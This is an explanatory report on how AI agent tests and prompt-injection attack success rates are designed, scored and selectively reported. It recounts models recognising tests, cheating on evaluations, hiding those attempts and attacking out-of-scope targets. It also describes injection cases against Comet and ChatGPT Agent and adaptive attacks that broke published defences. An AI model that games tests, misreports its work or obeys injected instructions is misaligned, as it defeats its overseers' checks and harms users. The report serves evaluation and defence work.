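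Large tests also take money and time. If one run of Porter cost $1 and took five minutes, 3,000 runs would cost $3,000 and take 250 hours, or less if the tester ran several copies at once. Supporting a claim of "under 0.01%" would take ten times the money and time. Someone would also have to check the results and make sure no real supplier received an order.

Even testers who work with a developer can have too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary.

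### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" or a website with only one page could reveal the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam went against his employer's interest when he wrote, in a statement quoted by NPR, that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

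Clean test runs are weaker evidence of safety the more often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose Porter recognises 90% of test runs as tests and always behaves well in those runs. Of 3,000 clean runs, only about 300 could have revealed misbehaviour, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use is 1% rather than 0.1%. If Porter recognises every test, no number of clean runs can set a limit. The tester usually does not know how often Porter recognises tests.

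An agent that recognizes a test can also fail in ways it might not in ordinary use. If it identifies a payment page as fake, it may skip the approval step because no real money is at stake, even though it might have asked for approval on a real page. A failure in an artificial test is still a reason to investigate, but the tester should try to reproduce it in a more realistic setting before drawing conclusions about ordinary use.

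Testers can make an agent less likely to recognize a test by using realistic documents and working websites. They can also compare test results with records of what the agent did for real customers, but they need the developer's cooperation to do so.

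## How much can the test set-up change a reported result?

A developer makes many choices when setting up a test, and different reasonable choices can produce very different results for the same model. Readers can't interpret a published result without knowing what those choices were.

### Nine choices

Suppose the vendor of Porter, the invented purchasing agent, wants to publish how often Porter asks for approval before it pays. The vendor could make Porter look better at every step of the test.

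| Choice | A setting that would flatter Porter |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Use only tidy invoices from familiar suppliers |
| Scaffold | Add a reminder to ask for approval that the customers' version lacks |
| Tools | Leave out the saved payment card, so Porter has little chance to pay |
| Budget | Stop each run before Porter reaches the payment page |
| Attempts | Run each task eight times and count the best run |
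| Safeguards | Switch on a payment filter that most customers don't have |
| Scoring of cheating | Count a payment as approved when Porter ticked the approval box itself |
| Model version | Test a newer model than the one customers use |
| Publication | Test ten set-ups and publish the best |

The choice of tasks alone can hide most of a problem. If Porter asks for approval in 98% of 150 easy purchases and 60% of 50 hard ones, its overall rate is 88.5%. If the vendor leaves out the hard purchases, it can report 98%. Tests against attackers also require choosing a set of attacks.

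### One success in eight, or eight in eight

An agent can score higher than a much stronger one if their developers score repeated tries differently. One measure, pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries. Another, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. With eight tries, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a pass@k of about 83% (1 − 0.8⁸), while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^k of only about 43% (0.9⁸).

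The first measure suits a claim about what an agent can do, especially if the ability is dangerous, because a criminal who uses an agent to break into a network can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The second suits a claim about safe behaviour, since Porter's customers need it to ask for approval before every payment. If Porter asks 90% of the time, there is a 57% chance that it fails to ask at least once in eight purchases.

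A success rate that allows several tries at each task may be much higher than the rate for a single try. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of taking apart compiled software. If the four tries at each task are independent, Astra's average success rate on a single try could be as low as 70%, because a 30% chance of failing each try gives about a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of failing all four.

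In practice, an agent's tries at the same task are often not independent. An agent that always solves the same 20% of tasks and always fails the rest will score 20% on both measures, however many tries it gets. Testers cannot work out one measure from the other, so they need to run each task repeatedly and count the results.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency separately from success. An agent that succeeds at a task in a share *p* of runs gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

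Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because it would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score, based on how often an agent breaks a rule multiplied by how severe the harm is, can hide them too. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99 out of 1, so a buyer would learn more from a count of severe failures.

### Three time horizons for one model

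METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

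METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depends on what the tester does with those runs.

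| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

All three rules have defects. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, though it might have. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is very wide. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do and produces an estimate far longer than any task in the suite.

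Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that for Claude Mythos. Whether Sol looks typical of leading models or far better than them therefore depends on the scoring rule. If OpenAI had run this test itself and published only the longest estimate, it could have defended the number as correctly calculated.

METR, an outside evaluator, considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, partly because of other benchmark scores that Sol's developer, OpenAI, had shared with it.

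Other models cheat too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some hacking tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside a task's scope or against its rules. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's detection software may have missed some cheating.

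Testers cannot solve the problem by asking the model what it did. The models in AISI's experiments did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff read the records of runs by hand before publishing capability results.

An attempt to cheat is evidence about an agent's safety, however it affects the capability score. A customer would want to know that Porter had tried to approve its own payment, even if the attempt failed. But a model may cheat more or less often in ordinary use than in a test. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

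### Two harnesses for one benchmark

The harness can matter as much as the scoring. In September 2026, for example, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model writes its own notes and carries them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses "compaction", which summarises a long history so it still fits in the model's memory.

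ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

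The two scores that attracted attention, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are the best for each harness and come from different effort levels. With effort fixed at "high", the two harnesses' scores differ by 45 percentage points. Astra's worst score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points higher than its best with the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

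OpenAI had already argued for its preferred settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain there that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They recommend these settings for comparing models because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex use them.

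OpenAI gains from the settings that make its models look best, but its argument is reasonable, because a customer who wants to know how well a product works should look at a test with the product's own harness. ARC Prize's reason for using its Standard harness is equally good, because it lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

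Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. In that comparison, Astra's score is almost thirteen times Sol's. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's score is still eight times Sol's.

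ARC-AGI-3 does not measure safety, but a vendor that reports safety results faces the same choice of harness.

### When the budget runs out

Testers limit how long an agent may work by capping its steps, time, spending or tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). AISI explains that these caps used to matter little because most models stopped making progress early, so raising the caps mainly made the test more expensive.

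Token caps now affect results a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models under different caps and measured the length of hacking task each could complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length from about 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, models succeeded only when the cap was at least 30 million tokens.

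A small token budget can make an agent look less capable than it is. Long tasks need more tokens, so the agent is more likely to run out before finishing them, and the tester records a failure that a larger budget might have prevented. A developer that wants to show its agent can't do something dangerous could get that result just by stopping the test early. AISI recommends reporting a curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. A larger budget doesn't always help, however. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

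### Tests with the safeguards off

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra in a configuration that the public does not use. The institute ran the test in a simulation before Astra's release, with the model's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the institute's task in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did it occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to specify which parts of the environment were in scope.

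Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2% of the test tasks with its filters off. This is evidence of what could happen if the filters failed, but the rate can't be applied to the public version, which has standard safeguards that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour. AISI, writing about an earlier test, explains that it switches the filters off to find out what a model can do, and that these conditions do not reflect how the public gets access. A test with the filters on would show how the product behaves, but it could make a badly behaved model look fine.

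The test's automatic replies may also have influenced the figure. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated that reply as approval, but a person might have refused permission. Astra could also have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently, so the test may understate or overstate the problem.

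Astra appears safer than Sol in OpenAI's launch announcement, the reverse of AISI's result. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0%. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results can be correct because the tasks differ, but neither shows that one model generally stays within its limits better than the other. To interpret OpenAI's comparison, a reader would also need to know whether Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards.

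Sometimes the test set-up isn't the one the testers intended. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models' safeguards were off and no human defenders were watching. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run excluded because an infrastructure fault cut it short. Excluding that run is reasonable, but a stricter tester could have counted it as a failure and reported 11 of 12, or 92%.

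### Flaws that show up in the logs

Most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers must also read the logs, which record what the agent received, did and produced. They read hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks and compared the faults they found with reports from AISI, METR and other evaluators.

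Some faults in the test set-up make agents look better than they are. Agents have found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, and web-browsing agents have gone to the site where the benchmark's data was stored. Faults can also make agents look worse, as when a scoring bug in one suite of software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks, so a failure may be due to a broken tool rather than a weak model.

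An agent can also pass a test while causing harm. Kirgis and colleagues cite findings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, in which agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. An average success rate also does not distinguish an agent that fails because of a typing error from one that fails by deleting a customer's files.

One case study examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Because its tasks contained errors and ambiguities, the benchmark understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeeded in all five of five attempts. The logs revealed faults that would probably cause serious failures in real use, so the scores also gave too little information about the agents' safety.

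Reading logs is practical on a fairly large scale. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests and found refusals and tool faults that affected their quality. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sets out a procedure and uses it to check whether a test of 40 hacking challenges worked as intended. The methods are imperfect, and Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that logs alone are enough.

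### Legitimate choice and selective reporting

Every test needs a harness, a budget and a scoring rule, so a developer does nothing wrong by choosing them. Removing faulty tasks can improve a benchmark. A developer reports selectively when it chooses what to publish based on the results and doesn't tell the reader.

Suppose Porter's vendor tries ten set-ups that each ask for approval in 90% of purchases over the long run, and tests each one on 50 purchases. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 96% on average. Publishing that score as Porter's would make a 10% failure rate look like 4%. The vendor could avoid this by retesting the best set-up on new purchases and publishing the new score.

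A reader can ask whether the developer fixed its rules before seeing the results, applied the same rules to all the products it compares, and tested the configuration its claim describes. A developer may have a good reason to change a rule halfway through, such as a scoring bug. It should then publish the result under both rules, as METR did with cheating.

Published results rarely contain enough detail to answer these questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers test results and flags missing details, and applies it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, the developers supplied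 none of the settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6%.

Outside confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, and they are weak evidence of whether developers intended to mislead anyone. Reuel and colleagues also rely on records that other people contributed, so a setting missing from their system may be documented elsewhere.

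### What a report must state

For someone else to repeat a test of an agent, the developer has to state at least:

- the exact model version and its settings, including reasoning effort;
- the harness version, with its prompts, tools and permissions;
- the tasks, and the reason for leaving any out;
- the budget for each run, and how many runs reached it;
- the number of runs per task, how the score combines them, and what happened to interrupted runs;
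- which safeguards were on, and whether customers have the same ones;
- how the scoring treats cheating, refusals and tool errors, and who or what did the scoring;
- the raw counts behind each percentage, for every set-up tested.

Some government evaluators already do much of this routinely. The report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI (2024), the American counterpart of the British institute, includes sections on agent design, repeated runs and cost, uncertainty, model settings and transcript review.

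Some details of a test should stay private, because later agents may find the answers online if the developer publishes the tasks, and full logs may contain customers' data. The developer can instead give this material to an outside tester and say publicly that it has done so. Even then, nobody can repeat the test once the developer has withdrawn the model version.

Porter's vendor could report the main result in a few lines: "We tested the version customers use, with its standard safeguards, on 200 purchases, eight times each. Porter asked for approval in 1,416 of 1,600 runs (88.5%). It asked all eight times for 129 of the 200 purchases. We excluded no runs, and we counted it as a failure when Porter approved its own payment."

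## What does a published attack success rate show?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the attacker achieves their goal. It is the usual measure of how well an agent resists prompt injection. Two testers can attack the same agent and calculate very different rates, because each has to decide what counts as an attack and as a success.

### Attempts, scenarios and attackers

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an invoice that tells Porter, the invented purchasing agent, to pay a stranger. Porter might make the payment, prepare it but stop because the user has to approve it, or only mention the stranger in its summary. A strict tester would count all three as successes for the attacker, while a lenient one would count only the first.

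Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which a hidden instruction scores well only if it extracts sensitive information from many different conversations, none of which the attacker has seen. Google points out that this is harder than making a model misbehave in some general way, so the same model would probably have a higher attack success rate if any misbehaviour counted.

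An attack success rate depends just as much on whether it counts attempts, scenarios or attackers. Suppose five attackers each make ten attempts in each of 20 scenarios, for 1,000 attempts in all. Thirty attempts succeed, all in the same four scenarios, and four of the five attackers succeed at least once. The attack success rate is 3% per attempt, 20% per scenario and 80% per attacker. Porter's vendor could publish any of these figures without making a false statement.

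Testers also have to decide whether to count attacks that the agent never encounters. When Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, in 2025, it counted only the attacks that each model encountered. This is sensible, since an agent that never opens a malicious email has not resisted it. If a tester plants 1,000 attacks, the agent encounters 400 and 40 succeed, the rate is 10% by Anthropic's rule but 4% if the tester counts every planted attack.

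An agent can have a low attack success rate for reasons that have little to do with security. It may be too weak to complete the attacker's task, or it may refuse so many requests that it is useless to customers. A tester should therefore also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the same safeguards on.

### How a small rate adds up

An attacker needs only one success, so the useful measure is pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 1% rate is therefore unlikely to deter an attacker who can easily try again.

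However, real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% for ten and over 99% for 100.

One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose Porter follows 10% of the malicious instructions it finds in supplier emails and none elsewhere, and that a tenth of the test scenarios involve supplier emails. The average success rate is then 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in all the email scenarios and in none of the others, so the rate per scenario is 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if every attempt had a 1% chance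 of success. But a real attacker who discovers the weakness will use only supplier emails, and will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

Attackers can also learn from failure, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once. If each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker then finds a method that gives each of the next 50 a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 95%. A vendor can lower that chance by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, but most benchmarks would not measure the effect of this defence.

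Success against one user may also carry over to others. A criminal might send the same email to 100,000 customers whose agents all run on the same model. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, there would be about 100 victims. But if the agents all respond in nearly the same way, the email could fail or succeed against almost all of them. An average success rate does not distinguish between these possibilities.

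### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to measure resistance is to run a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models, which is cheap and easy to repeat. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence and keeps revising the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Criminals can do this too, so the adaptive test is closer to the real threat.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

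| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
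| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported a success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching themselves and found rates as low as 1%. The fixed tests were therefore accurate for the attacks they contained, but a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

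People were even more effective than software. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of scenarios, an automated adaptive attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. This combined success rate of 100% does not show what share of individual attackers would succeed.

These figures don't mean that nine in ten attacks on a commercial agent will work. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their software for attacking the filters also had access to each filter's confidence scores, which an outsider may not have. Most of the defences came from research papers, and a finished product may add approval steps and limits on what the agent can reach. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which can stop unsophisticated attackers.

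*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that the simpler defences Google assessed did well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones.

A fixed set of attacks can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's models on jailbreaks built to defeat the earlier ones, and acknowledges that those models were bound to do worse. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

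### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report

The three companies now publish far more about prompt injection than most agent vendors do, but their results are hard to compare. The Astra figures below come from OpenAI's system card. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and by the news site VentureBeat and the firm Digital Applied (2026). The Gemini figure comes from Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon*, a short news article and a weaker source than the others. "Not reported" means that a detail is missing from these sources, though the developer may have published it elsewhere.

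| Model | Surface | Source of attacks | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | Adaptive attacker | Rate is per attempt | Off | 31.5% | None here |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0% | None here |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | Not reported | 0.41% | Opus 4.8, 2.09% |
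| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Not reported | 200 | On | 57.1% | Same model, safeguards off, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not reported | Gray Swan | 15 | Not reported | 2.0% | Opus 4.8, 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Content from third parties | OpenAI's automated attacker | Rate is per query | Not reported | 0.21% | Earlier result, 3.77% |
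| Gemini 4 Neon | Not reported | Gray Swan | Not reported | Not reported | 0% | None here |

Rows marked "None here" cannot be compared with any other row, and the remaining rows can be compared only as the last column describes. The Gray Swan results were 0% for Gemini, 2.0% for Claude and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's test used attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's attack arena in 2026. Unless Anthropic and Google used the same attacks, the same number of attempts and similar safeguards, the different results may reflect differences between the tests more than differences between the models. Attacks that people developed against one company's models may also work less well against another's.

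The fall from 31.5% to 0% in the browser rows needs similar caution. Both tests had 129 cases, so they may well be the same test, but Opus 4.8 ran without safeguards, and Opus 5 may have had them. Even if the model accounts for the whole improvement, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule of three. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, so the model is not immune to prompt injection in general.

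An attack success rate measured in one setting is also a poor guide to the rate in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards, resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

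An average over several attack surfaces can hide large differences between them. *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, lists overall success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three other models in between. On Wizwand, attacks through group chats have a 100% success rate against all five models, while the rates for attacks through email range from 2% to 20%. The group-chat test has only 15 cases, but its results would be more useful than the average to a company planning to put an agent in its staff chat.

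OpenAI reports how often a model resists attacks rather than how often attacks succeed, which can make large changes look small. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. This means the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat also warns against comparing the 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5%, because OpenAI tested known attacks on one surface, while Anthropic's attacker adapted during the test.

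Developers also differ in how they test their models and report the results. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on four surfaces, held a one-week bug bounty and disclosed that the coding results were worse than the previous model's. VentureBeat found no figure for prompt injection in the card for Google's Gemini 3. Google's safety report for the later Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class". He also complains that he often couldn't tell what the published scores meant, and that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead.

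Newer models have already replaced some of those in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but that in one respect it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Google says Gemini 4 Neon keeps the larger Carbon model's level of protection, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. A customer would need Carbon's results to know what that level is.

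The 2025 results for Claude in Chrome are historical, but they show how much safeguards can contribute. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded without extra safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The 1.4% is a rate per attack, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could have been much higher.

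### Why developers keep their attacks private

Published attacks can help criminals, and some may work on other companies' agents. Publishing them also makes the next test less useful, because developers can train a model to resist those examples without making it much better at resisting new ones. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

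But when the attacks are secret, readers have to trust that the developer used strong ones. Google notes that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Nasr and colleagues published their methods despite the risk of misuse, because they thought it more dangerous to let people rely on defences that only appear to work. Their argument is strongest for research defences that few people use. An attack that still works on a popular agent can do more harm, so there is a better case for keeping it private until the developer fixes the fault.

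Secrecy alone also doesn't prevent training to the test, because a developer can train and test a model with its own attacks. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the 0.21% in the table comes from GPT-Red tests of Astra's resistance to prompt injection. If attempts were independent, a rate of 0.21% would produce at least one success within 15 attempts about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. The larger number of attempts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The outsider's attacks were clearly harder for Astra to resist, but the two tests use different scenarios, so this doesn't prove that Astra is specially prepared for GPT-Red.

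One remedy is a held-out set of attacks that the developer has never seen. An outside tester writes the attacks, runs them and gives the developer only a score. The tester has to replace the set regularly, because a developer that receives enough scores can tune its model to improve them without seeing the attacks. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. Outsiders can also attack a whole product rather than run a benchmark, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with ChatGPT Agent.

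Developers can also state the attacker's resources. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI shows how the rate at which Astra withstands every attempt changes with the number of attempts. A full statement would also cover the attacker's time, computing power and knowledge of the defence. Knowledge of the defence alone made a large difference in attacks on MELON, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell their human testers how the defences work.

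A customer can then compare the number of attempts in the test with the number a real attacker could make. Fifteen may be realistic for an attacker who has to build a convincing website each time, but someone who attacks Porter by email can make thousands.

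## Where have deployed agents behaved differently from what their documentation says?

Once an agent is on sale, outsiders can compare what it does with what its vendor promised. Government testers, security firms, journalists and customers have all found differences. When a safeguard fails, the fix depends on the cause. The vendor may never have built the safeguard, may have built it too weakly or may have configured it wrongly. Or the safeguard may have been only an instruction that the model could fail to follow.

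### ChatGPT Agent's layered protections

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with several protections against attackers, and its system card disclosed weaknesses that testers had already found. VentureBeat reports that 16 security researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test the agent and found seven "universal exploits". A wider group of testers submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

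CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had early access to OpenAI's agent and later tested the released product by attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new software flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

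CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other security measures. It then combined them with agent hijacking, which NIST describes as a type of prompt injection. The attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about 50% of the time. Conventional security testers might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a prompt injection benchmark would not have included them.

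OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and published the finding itself in September 2025. The admission is credible because it shows that the product's protections failed, but CAISI already knew about the failure, and OpenAI presents the episode as a success for cooperation with governments. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts CAISI made. The 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate would run from about 19% to 81% if 5 of 10 attempts succeeded, and from about 40% to 60% if 50 of 100 did.

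Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described gaps in the product's configuration that could let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration to close them. AISI had advantages that criminals lack, such as details of the safeguards' design and an exemption from account bans. It tested prototypes as well as finished products, so some of the gaps may never have reached customers.

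### Comet and hidden instructions

Perplexity advertised its Comet browser as having "enterprise-grade security", a phrase that Tom's Hardware calls a red flag. The phrase is too vague to disprove with a test, but Perplexity has also made a more specific claim about an audit.

Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the firm showed in April 2025 that a malicious web page could make the browser's assistant send a user's private emails to an attacker when the user simply asked for a summary of the page. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says there that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

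On 25 July 2025, shortly after the launch, engineers at Brave found the same kind of weakness in the released browser. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed text from web pages to the model without separating it from the user's instructions. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a page that contained a hidden malicious comment. The assistant then gave away what an attacker needed to take over the user's Perplexity account, without any further action by the user.

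Perplexity acknowledged the report and issued a fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. The problem appeared to be solved on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

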